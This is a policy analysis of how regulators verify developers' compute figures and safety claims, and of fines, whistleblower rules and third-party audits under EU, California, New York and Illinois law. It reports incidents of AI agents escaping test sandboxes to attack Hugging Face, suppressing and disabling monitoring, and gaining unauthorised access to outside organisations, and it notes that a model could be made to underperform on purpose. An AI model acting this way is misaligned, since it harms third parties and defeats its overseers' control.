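Comparing the two estimates works only for a run the developer has declared. Erben and colleagues treat undeclared runs as a separate problem, because officials first have to find out that a run took place. They also concede that the comparison cannot detect fraud, since a developer can invent a consistent set of figures.

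Reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the developer's software rewards good answers, is easier to overlook. Applying 6ND to the original training data leaves it out. For DeepSeek-V3 the omission is trivial, since all the later training took 0.2 percent of the hours. But Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek used about 20 percent of the compute for R1, its reasoning model, on training after the main run. Complete hardware logs would include this training, but officials would need to know the logs were complete.

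Synthetic data, meaning training text that a model wrote, can make an even larger difference. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter. Suppose that one trillion of the 14.8 trillion tokens for a model like DeepSeek-V3 were synthetic and came from a model of the same size. If the developer had kept one in ten of the tokens it generated, it would have to add 7.4 × 10^23 operations, for a total of 4.0 × 10^24. If it had kept one in a hundred, it would have to add ten times as much:

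3.3 × 10^24 + 2 × (37 × 10^9) × (100 × 10^12) = 1.07 × 10^25 operations

The first developer would be well below the EU threshold and the second over it, even though their models and training sets would be the same size. The discarded text leaves no trace in the finished model.

Erben and colleagues would exclude the computing power used to generate most synthetic data, partly because auditors struggle to tell whether a dataset contains synthetic data or which model generated it. The Commission decided to count private synthetic data. That follows the AI Act more closely, because the Act's preamble lists synthetic data generation among the activities to be counted, but it makes the total harder to check.

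Figures just below the threshold are the hardest to challenge. The two methods can differ by a factor of two even when the developer is honest, and Erben and colleagues suggest treating a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of a violation. If a developer used 1.2 × 10^25 operations and reported 9 × 10^24, the gap would be far smaller than that, and an official couldn't tell whether the developer had made an ordinary error or deliberately lowered the estimate to stay out of the upper tier. Comparing the methods is much better at catching a developer that reports a tenth of its true total.

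### Which checks exist today

Officials would need information from someone other than the developer to do more than check whether the reported figures are consistent. Several sources could provide it, but most are not yet part of any routine check.

| Check | What it could reveal | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing both methods | A careless or badly inconsistent total | Possible now; the EU can demand the data but doesn't require both estimates |
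| Estimating compute from performance | A total far too low for the model's ability | Possible now, but rough |
| Cloud companies' records | A false total, if the developer rents its chips | The companies hold much of the data; regulators have no routine access |
| Identifying large cloud customers | Who could have made an undeclared run | Proposed for AI; banks already do something similar |
| Tracking chips and clusters | Who could have made an undeclared run | Possible in part from public information |
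| Energy records | Chip-hours that are too low | EU documentation includes energy use, but the developer reports it |
| Whistleblowers | Either kind of violation | Legal protection exists in California and the EU |
| Logging on the chips themselves | Either kind of violation | Not available when Erben and colleagues wrote in 2025 |

Independent analysts already estimate the compute of well-known models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported in October that, by such estimates, only a few models exceeded California's threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. *California's Landmark AI Law Demands Transparency From Leading AI Developers*, a guide to SB 53 by the law firm Crowell & Moring, quotes a forecast of about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Officials can use the analysts' estimates to decide which companies to ask about. The estimates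 are weaker evidence about a closed model near the threshold, because analysts have to guess many of the figures that DeepSeek published for its own models.

Analysts can also check reported compute against a model's performance. Models trained with more compute generally predict text better and do better on many tasks, so a model that performs unusually well for its reported compute is worth investigating. But better data, better algorithms or training on a larger model's outputs can produce the same result. Overclaims also make this check less reliable, because a benchmark score inflated by leaked answers would make an honest compute figure look too low. A developer that wanted to hide a large training run could also make the model score badly on purpose.

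Cloud companies are probably the most useful independent source for developers that rent their chips. They already record which hardware each customer used and for how long, for billing. These records give an upper limit on the compute available for training, though the companies would need more detailed data to tell training from other work. A developer could evade the check by dividing a run between several cloud companies. The records are also less independent if the developer and the cloud company belong to the same group, as Google's AI and cloud businesses do.

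The legal obstacles are larger than the technical ones. Erben and colleagues say it is unclear whether the AI Act lets officials obtain cloud records, and about three quarters of data centres are outside Europe. They suggest a voluntary version, in which a developer asks its cloud company for data to support its own figure. Honest developers near the threshold would have a good reason to do this. A dishonest developer could decline, although its refusal would be informative if most others took part.

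SB 1047, a California bill vetoed in 2024, would have required operators of computing clusters, such as cloud companies, to have written policies for customers who bought enough compute to train a covered model, according to a summary on LegiPlex, a site that tracks legislation. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act place duties only on developers.

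The US government had also begun to build such a system. President Biden's 2023 executive order required American cloud companies to identify foreign customers who trained highly capable models on their hardware. It also required companies to report any cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations a second, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

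Tracking clusters works better for California's threshold of 10^26 operations than for the EU's of 10^25. DeepSeek's 2,048 chips have a combined peak of about 2 × 10^18 operations a second, which is 2 percent of the reporting limit in Biden's order. At the speed DeepSeek achieved, they would take nearly five years to reach California's threshold but less than six months to reach the EU's. A company could cross the EU threshold with a cluster too small to attract attention. Officials could find more clusters by requiring chip makers to disclose large sales, or by using satellite images and energy data. Erben and colleagues think the more intrusive methods may suit only companies already under strong suspicion.

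Outsiders could check the reported chip-hours against electricity records. An H800 draws up to about 0.7 kilowatts, so 2.788 million hours would use up to about 2 gigawatt-hours for the chips alone. If the meter showed three times as much after allowing for cooling and other equipment, the developer would have to explain the difference. There might be a good explanation, since data centres usually run many jobs at once. The reading is independent only if it comes from the electricity supplier or the data centre rather than the developer's own documentation.

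Verification built into the hardware would be the most direct check. Under the proposals Erben and colleagues describe, each chip would log its activity, regulators would inspect the logs regularly, and someone would track chips from the factory onward so that developers couldn't train on unregistered ones. This could expose false totals and undeclared runs. But the system would need new technology and cooperation between governments, chip makers, cloud companies and developers worldwide, so it can't help with the reports regulators receive now.

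### California's search for a definition it can verify

Under SB 53, the difficulty of checking compute is a reason to reconsider the law's definitions. The statute, as archived by AGORA, lists "external verifiability" among the criteria for the Department of Technology's yearly recommendations on those definitions. The department must also favour definitions that are simple and that let a company know early, if possible before training, whether the law will cover it.

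Those aims conflict. A developer can estimate compute before training, but outsiders struggle to confirm it afterwards. With a benchmark threshold, outsiders could rerun the test, but nobody would know the score until the model existed, and a developer could make the model underperform. Annual revenue, which already separates large frontier developers from the rest, is probably the easiest to verify because companies keep financial accounts for other purposes. But revenue doesn't measure how capable a model is, and a well-funded startup may have very little.

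The DeepSeek case shows that a threshold based on training cost depends heavily on what the cost includes. Even the price of computing varies. Erben and colleagues cite about $7 million as the rough equivalent of 10^25 operations, but at DeepSeek's reported cost per operation, that many operations would cost about $17 million.

A definition can also be easy to verify but leave out models that matter. The Carnegie Endowment points out that DeepSeek's models fell below California's threshold, although US government tests indicated they were far more vulnerable to hijacking than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

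The department can only recommend changes to the definition of a covered developer. Earlier drafts of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General change it by regulation, but a California Assembly committee analysis records that lawmakers replaced this power with the yearly recommendations. If the department finds a definition that is easier to verify, the legislature will have to pass another law to adopt it.

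The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. On its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the California Department of Technology invited comments until 1 June 2026 and asked people not to send confidential or proprietary information, so the consultation was not a way to collect developers' private compute records. The state's register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no filing in August 2026.

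Other state officials have moved faster. On 18 November 2026, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations from the Government Operations Agency. They include independent verification during training and a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. The announcement doesn't explain how anyone would measure the computing power involved.

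A bill introduced soon afterwards would make outside checks more important. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta and Senator Josh Becker want to limit the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving labs can devote to recursive self-improvement. The Office of Emergency Services would adjust the caps every quarter, and the labs would have to file independently verified safety reports every month. To enforce the caps, the state would need to know what each lab's chips were doing as well as how many hours they ran. Billing and electricity records can help with the hours, but a lab's own logs are the most obvious evidence of how it divided them between research on new models and everything else.

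## Do penalties for misstatement deter it?

California's maximum fine is too small to stop a large developer that would profit from misstating a risk. The EU's maximum is large enough in principle, but by early December 2026 the European Commission had not fined any developer under the rules that set it. Both fines also depend on officials finding out that a report is false, which a developer may consider unlikely.

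### When a false report pays

A developer that cares only about money will file a false report if:

G > p × F + q × R

G is what the company gains from the false report, for example by avoiding a delay to a release. F is the fine, and p is the chance that an authority discovers the falsehood, proves it and imposes the fine. R is the business the company would lose if the public found out, and q is the chance that the public finds out. Usually q is higher than p, because a journalist or a former employee can expose a company without winning a court case.

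Suppose two companies each have a test result suggesting that their new model is dangerous. The small one has annual revenue of €20 million and the very large one has €300 billion, roughly as much as Google's parent, Alphabet. Reporting the result honestly would delay the release by a month, which would cost the small company €1 million and the large one €500 million. The table shows how likely the maximum fine would have to be to make lying unprofitable, ignoring any effect on reputation. The calculations use an exchange rate of one dollar to one euro.

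| Company | Law | Maximum fine | Gain from lying | Chance of a fine needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | SB 53 | None | €1 million | No fine applies |
| Small | AI Act | €15 million | €1 million | 6.7% |
| Very large | SB 53 | $1 million per violation | €500 million | Even certainty is not enough |
| Very large | AI Act | €9 billion | €500 million | 5.6% |

The AI Act caps fines at 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three percent of the small company's turnover is €600,000, so its cap is €15 million, or nine months of revenue. If the Commission imposed a tenth of the maximum, the chance of a fine would have to be 67 percent for the small company and 56 percent for the large one to deter misstatement.

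Under SB 53, the very large company would have to commit 500 violations before the maximum fines matched its gain. The statute does not define what counts as one violation, so a court might count several in a single report, but it is very unlikely to count 500. A company just above California's $500 million revenue threshold might lose $10 million from a month's delay, which is ten times the maximum fine for one violation.

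In California, then, most of the deterrence has to come from reputation. If the very large company saw a 10 percent chance of exposure, it would have to expect exposure to cost it about €5 billion of business before honest reporting became more profitable. A loss that size is possible, since it is under 2 percent of the company's annual revenue, but customers who mainly want a capable model may stay even if a report understated its dangers.

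### What California and New York punish

SB 53 forbids all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own frameworks. These bans can apply to a blog post or an interview, because they aren't limited to the documents the law requires.

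The ban does not cover benchmark scores as such. An inflated mathematics score like K2 Think's is not a claim about catastrophic risk. But a score on a hacking test could fall under the ban if the developer used it to argue that its model could not carry out a serious cyberattack.

The exemption for honest mistakes also requires the statement to have been reasonable, so sincere belief is not enough if the developer ignored obvious signs that its test was broken. But a developer that used the same weak test as its competitors could argue that relying on it was reasonable.

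SB 53's ban also covers more developers than its fines do. According to the text archived by AGORA, only large frontier developers face civil penalties, so a frontier developer with revenue below $500 million can break the ban without risking a fine under the statute. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, and its size depends on the severity of the violation.

A large developer can also be liable for failing to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework. The good-faith exemption covers only statements, so it does not excuse these failures. They are also easier to prove than a false test result, since anyone can check whether a document is missing, but an official needs the underlying data to show that a result is false.

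An earlier draft of SB 53 set the maximum penalty at $10 million, but legislators cut it to $1 million before passing the bill. The change makes little difference to the largest companies, since a month's delay could cost them far more than either amount. It matters more for companies near the revenue threshold.

New York's RAISE Act allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The legislature originally approved limits ten times as high. Higher penalties for repeat violations make sense for reports that companies file regularly, but $3 million is less than 1 percent of the very large company's gain in the example.

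### The EU's cap for misleading information

Legal commentators disagree about how much the EU can fine a developer for giving the Commission misleading information. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a general maximum of 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, and a lower one of 1 percent or €7.5 million for providers that fail to comply with information requests or deny access for evaluations. For Alphabet, the difference between the two maximums would be about €6 billion.

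The law has no lower tier of fines for these providers. The European Commission's *Article 101*, which reproduces the version in force since July 2026, sets a single cap of 3 percent or €15 million. The cap applies to supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" as well as to breaking the Act's other rules, refusing access to a model and ignoring an order to reduce a risk. The lower figure probably comes from Article 99, which covers other companies. Sorena's *EU AI Act Enforcement*, a compliance guide, lists 1 percent or €7.5 million for misleading information under that article and treats fines for model providers separately.

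Article 101 covers negligence as well as intent, so the Commission does not have to prove that a developer lied. It can therefore apply to careless errors like those behind most of the small labs' inflated scores. It also covers incomplete information, which matters because a developer can mislead officials by leaving out its most worrying test.

When setting a fine, up to the maximum, the Commission must consider how serious the violation was and how long it lasted, keep the fine proportionate, and take account of commitments the company has made, including under the Code of Practice. It must also show the company its preliminary findings and hear the company's reply. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

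All of this takes time, so the Commission needs long deadlines. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules that would give the Commission five years to impose a fine. Six kinds of investigative step would each restart the period, up to a limit of ten years. A long period raises the chance of a fine, because evidence of a false report may emerge only when an employee leaves or a model causes harm. But a company may care less about a fine several years away than about beating a competitor this month.

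The Commission cannot yet act against some models. According to the law firm WSGR, providers generally have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

The first public accusations under SB 53 came from the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies' safety policies, and were about broken promises rather than false test results.

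In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, without safeguards that OpenAI's own safety policy required. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking ability as "high", which the Midas Project believed should have triggered protections against the model acting contrary to its developer's wishes. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the policy's wording was ambiguous. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that this one had not shown that ability. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

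The second accusation is about a newer document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which SB 53 requires and OpenAI published in May 2026. It sets risk tiers in four categories: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini (2026) explains in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI committed to assessing each new model in all four categories and giving it a tier from one to three, with different safeguards for each tier.

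OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the three system cards gives a tier in any category. In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times. OpenAI had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, and rated Astra's hacking ability "critical", the highest level. But the Midas Project points out that that framework has no assessment for loss of control.

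OpenAI told Forlini that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices fitted particular legal requirements.

Whether this amounts to a violation depends on facts OpenAI has not published, and no court has ruled on the allegation. If OpenAI assigned the tiers internally but left them out of the system cards, a violation would depend on whether its summaries were complete enough. If it never assigned them, it may have failed to follow its own framework. OpenAI could also argue that an assessment under the older policy meets the commitment, though that argument is weakest for loss of control.

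The maximum fine would be $3 million if a court treated each release as one violation, or $12 million if it counted each release's four missing categories separately. Neither amount is large for a company of OpenAI's size.

The Midas Project could make its case by comparing two kinds of public document, without access to OpenAI's test data. SB 53 may therefore work reasonably well against a company that omits something it promised to publish. But comparing public documents would not reveal that a published loss-of-control assessment was wrong.

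The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that several companies tend to put releases ahead of their commitments when the two conflict. It also objects that the companies write the standards by which others judge them. Both accusations against OpenAI depended on the wording of a policy that OpenAI had written, and the company defended itself each time with its own reading of that policy.

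### California's suit over the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, the company that hosts many publicly available models. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July and said the agents had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to get into Hugging Face's servers (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

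On 16 November California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in the San Francisco Superior Court. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack that lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. Bonta alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored earlier signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it.

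The suit is mainly about public assurances, not benchmark scores or formal safety reports. Bonta calls several of them misleading:

- that OpenAI had appropriate safeguards throughout the development of its products;
- that it monitored its models robustly;
- that its sandboxes were secure enough to contain the models it tested;
- that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight.

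Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. He also says the company recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during tests.

OpenAI has not yet had to answer these allegations at trial. Bonta's claim that OpenAI heard about the attack from the victim comes from OpenAI's own account, and it is hard to reconcile with constant oversight. The claim that a culture of rapid growth caused the attack is much harder to prove.

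OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions. He also said the company had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office, but Bonta alleges that it answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

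The complaint's title page cites two older laws, not SB 53. The first is the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second is a section of the Civil Code that lets public bodies act against a public nuisance, which is something that endangers or obstructs the community. The ban on unlawful practices lets a prosecutor rely on violations of other statutes, so Bonta could still try to invoke SB 53 through it.

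SB 53's ban on false statements might well apply to some of these assurances. Under the law, catastrophic risk includes large-scale cyberattacks by models and loss of control, so a false statement about how OpenAI contains its models could count as one about managing that risk.

But the older laws offer Bonta more. He wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones, while SB 53 provides only for a fine of up to $1 million per violation. The Unfair Competition Law also has no exemption for good faith. Its fines are only $2,500 per violation, but courts can count a separate violation for each misleading communication or each person deceived. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson under that law and a related false advertising law for its marketing of pelvic implants. A developer with millions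 of customers therefore risks more under ordinary consumer law than under the state's AI law.

### Why SB 53's incident rules did not apply

Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state concluded the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for a mandatory incident report. This is because the law defines a critical safety incident narrowly, and nobody reported any deaths or injuries, or damage on the scale of a catastrophic risk.

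The remaining possibility was the clause on models that deceive their developer, but an agent that escapes through a software vulnerability has not necessarily deceived anyone. Some other incidents might fit the clause better. Bonta points to OpenAI's October report that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If OpenAI decides that such an episode does not meet the definition, it risks a fine only if the Attorney General learns enough to disagree.

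State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Pho that choosing the narrower law had been a mistake. The attack supports his criticism on incident reporting. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and told OpenAI, so news of this incident did not depend on the law. People outside OpenAI might not have learned of a similar escape that harmed only the company's own systems.

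A group of 15 states has also asked OpenAI to account for the incident, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

### What the EU has done since August

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its new powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reports that more than 30 providers received requests.

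In October the Commission confirmed that it had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents. It questioned Anthropic because one of the company's recent models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euronews reported that the AI Office thought the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

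The Commission later also asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). By 6 December it was assessing the replies, and formal investigations could open that month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

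These requests improve companies' incentives even before anyone is fined. A vague assurance on a company's website carries little risk under the AI Act, but an incorrect or incomplete answer to a formal question can bring a fine of 3 percent of turnover. A specific question, such as how many times a company lost control of its agents, also leaves the company less room to choose what to reveal.

Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the attacks themselves. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act applies to a model that escapes during testing. The Act's duties fall on companies that place models on the EU market, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental versions. If that puts the attacks outside the law, the Commission may have to rely on what the companies promised about testing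 and security for the models they sell.

The AI Office has limited means of checking the answers. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that it had 145 staff in July, including 34 in the regulation and compliance team and 38 in the AI safety team. That is roughly one compliance official for each provider that received a request. The Commission has proposed another 38 posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. According to Uuk, a group of civil society organisations and researchers, including Stuart Russell, has urged EU leaders to build the capacity to verify what providers declare, such as their compute and evaluation results.

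Politics may also lower the chance of a large fine. When the EU announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and threatened consequences. Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years. Fines will probably take longer than that, judging by the EU's rules for online platforms. Christoph notes that the Commission opened proceedings against several large platforms soon after those rules took effect, but none led to a fine in the first year.

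### Small labs outside these laws

SB 53's fines don't apply to most small labs that exaggerate a benchmark score, but general laws against deception do. California's Unfair Competition Law covers companies of any size and, as The Criterion AI points out, doesn't depend on any AI statute. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive claims to customers anywhere in the country. In 2025 it took action against Workado, a small company that had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98 percent accurate, although independent testing found 53 percent accuracy on general text. Securities law protects investors, including those who buy shares in private startups. Also in 2025, US authorities charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with raising more than $40 million by claiming that AI handled purchases that human workers were making. EU countries ban misleading claims to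 consumers under a common directive. These laws are easier to apply to paid products and investment pitches than to a free model like Reflection 70B, because it is harder to show that anyone bought something because of the false score.

### Do penalties make companies say less?

A company that fears a fine may write less in its safety reports, and in vaguer terms, because every additional statement could turn out to be wrong. OpenAI might have avoided the September allegation if its framework had never mentioned tiers. Anthropic voluntarily disclosed much of the alarming information in its August risk report, and a higher fine might have discouraged that disclosure.

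A law can counter this by specifying what a report must contain, so that leaving something out is also a violation. The EU comes closer to this than California does. Its code asks for all relevant evaluation results, and Article 101 treats incomplete information like misleading information. California requires only summaries of assessments that each company designs, so a company can reduce its exposure by promising fewer assessments and describing them briefly. Raising SB 53's maximum fine without specifying more precisely what reports must contain could make them less useful.

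Another answer is to treat companies leniently when they correct their own mistakes. The economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell analysed this in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). Suppose a violator who stays silent has a 10 percent chance of a €9 billion fine, an expected cost of €900 million. If the fine for those who confess is slightly below €900 million, violators do better to confess. They still expect to pay almost as much, so deterrence hardly changes, and the authority no longer has to investigate those who come forward.

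Reputation complicates the result. A company that confesses publicly suffers the damage for certain, while one that stays silent suffers it only if someone finds out. With S for the reduced fine, confessing is cheaper if:

S + R < p × F + q × R

Suppose exposure would cost the very large company €500 million in lost business, and p and q are both 10 percent. Under the AI Act, staying silent has an expected cost of €950 million, so the company will confess if the reduced fine is below €450 million. Under SB 53, staying silent has an expected cost of about €50 million, nearly all of it from the risk to the company's reputation. Confessing costs at least €500 million, so the company will stay silent even if California waives the fine.

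California could encourage companies to correct false reports by accepting corrections in confidence, which would remove most of the damage to their reputations. But the public would keep relying on the false report, at least for a while. One compromise is to let the company correct its report to officials first and publish the correction after a fixed period. SB 53 lets a developer amend an incident report when it learns more, but does not reduce the fine for companies that correct a misstatement.

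Leniency also works only for errors the developer knows about. A developer cannot report a bug in its test code before finding it. If finding it creates a duty to report and a possible fine, the developer has a reason not to look. An authority can reduce that problem by reserving its heaviest fines for developers that ignored warning signs or never checked.

### Employees who know the report is wrong

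Whistleblowers can raise the chance of detecting misstatements that public documents don't reveal. An employee may know that the company ran a test badly, left out a result or misdescribed its monitoring. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the information, so an honest mistake doesn't remove the protection.

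The rules for a lawsuit favour the employee. Once the employee shows that the report probably contributed to a dismissal or other punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. The court can order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and to pay the employee's legal fees if the employee wins. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. Every quarter, they must share the reports with their directors and officers, except those accused in them.

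SB 53's special whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments that narrowed this group. An engineer who notices a false benchmark result while working on something else may fall outside it, but would still have California's general protection for employees who report a breach of the law, which SB 53 expressly preserves. The general protection helps less when the danger is serious but the company has broken no rule.

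SB 53 protects reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not reports to journalists. It offers whistleblowers no reward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays them 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. The same share of SB 53's maximum fine would be $100,000 to $300,000, which may not persuade a well-paid researcher to risk a career.

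The AI Office has its own whistleblower tool, according to Mätzler. California's Attorney General must publish anonymized information about employees' reports each year, starting in January 2027. The first publication should give an early indication of whether anyone uses the protection.

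## Would mandatory third-party verification fix the problem?

Mandatory third-party verification would catch many misstatements that fines alone don't deter, but only if the verifiers test a developer's claims independently and don't rely on that developer for their next contract. Illinois is the first US state to require annual audits of large AI developers, but its law doesn't guarantee either condition. An experiment with pollution audits in India suggests that the auditor's independence matters a great deal.

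### What the laws require so far

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to disclose how much outside evaluators took part in its risk assessments, even if none did. In July 2025 an Assembly committee added mandatory third-party audits to an earlier draft despite objections from technology companies, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025). Auditors would have checked each year whether developers followed their own safety protocols (Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025). The audits would not have begun until 2030, to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. Lawmakers dropped them before passing the bill.

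Illinois has since adopted the idea, with an earlier start date. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls it the first state mandate for such audits. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) notes that the rest of the law borrows heavily from California and New York. The law applies the audit rule only to large frontier developers, which it defines as SB 53 does.

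The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each of these companies to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. A company that crosses the thresholds later has 90 days before the duty begins. The auditor checks compliance with one section of the Act, which requires companies to follow a frontier AI framework, publish transparency reports and summarise the risks of internal use. The same section bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor who takes the text literally must therefore check whether the company's safety claims are true, as well as whether it published the right documents. The audit does not cover the duty to report incidents, which is in a different section.

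The Act directs auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which hardly exist yet for frontier models. It does not require them to repeat any of the developer's tests. Their report must state whether the company has substantially complied, describe and explain any material departures, and assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. It must also describe the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

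Under the Act, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor must also have experience employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety. But the developer chooses the auditor, pays the fee and can hire someone else the following year. The Act doesn't limit how long a firm can audit the same developer, or make the auditor's staff wait before taking a job with that developer.

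On 9 September 2026, California's Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which lets the state designate expert bodies called independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. Neither law requires developers to undergo an audit. The text of SB 813, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), expressly rules out such a requirement, and the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes the scheme as voluntary.

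SB 813 gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how it will choose these bodies and when it will suspend them, for example over misrepresentations in an audit report. The law gives developers one reason to volunteer for an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the court can consider an audit that followed a standard identified under the law, although the audit doesn't decide the case.

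From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 will require anyone who sells or conducts audits of compliance with state law to register, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registered auditors must avoid financial and business ties that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, and the public can report misconduct. An earlier draft banned auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, but the final law only bans them from seeking or accepting a job there while they are taking part in the audit.

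The EU's Code of Practice requires more than California does. A company that signs it must have qualified independent evaluators test its model for systemic risks, in addition to its own tests, with two exceptions. The first is for a model that is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, which depends largely on the developer's own comparison of the two. The second is for a company that looked for qualified evaluators early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. That company must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. This second exception will excuse the most companies while evaluators are scarce.

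| Scheme | Must the developer undergo an outside check? | Who chooses the checker? | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No | The developer, if it wants one | January 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, if it has signed and no exception applies | The developer | August 2025 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Yes, every year, if it is a large frontier developer | The developer | January 2028 |
| California's SB 813 | No | The developer, if it wants one | Criteria due by January 2028 |
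| California's AB 1405 | No, but auditors must register | The developer | January 2029 |

The developer chooses the evaluator in every row of the table. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can instead appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. The Commission can do so only when it finds a company's answers insufficient or suspects a systemic risk, so these evaluations will not be routine.

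California lawmakers introduced the Assure Act on 7 December 2026. The bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, adds that state officials could halt a model's training in an emergency. Lawmakers may still weaken the bill, as they weakened SB 53 by removing its audit requirement.

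### How much an audit lets a reader believe

An audit can mean reading a company's documents or spending months testing its models. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

The auditors would verify a company's claims about safety and security, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and good industry practice. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the model, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Auditors would examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions, because a model can cause harm even if the company never releases it.

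| Level | How the auditor works | What a reader can reasonably believe | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company | A particular system has the properties described, if the company's information is honest | The best of current practice; proposed as a starting point for all frontier AI |
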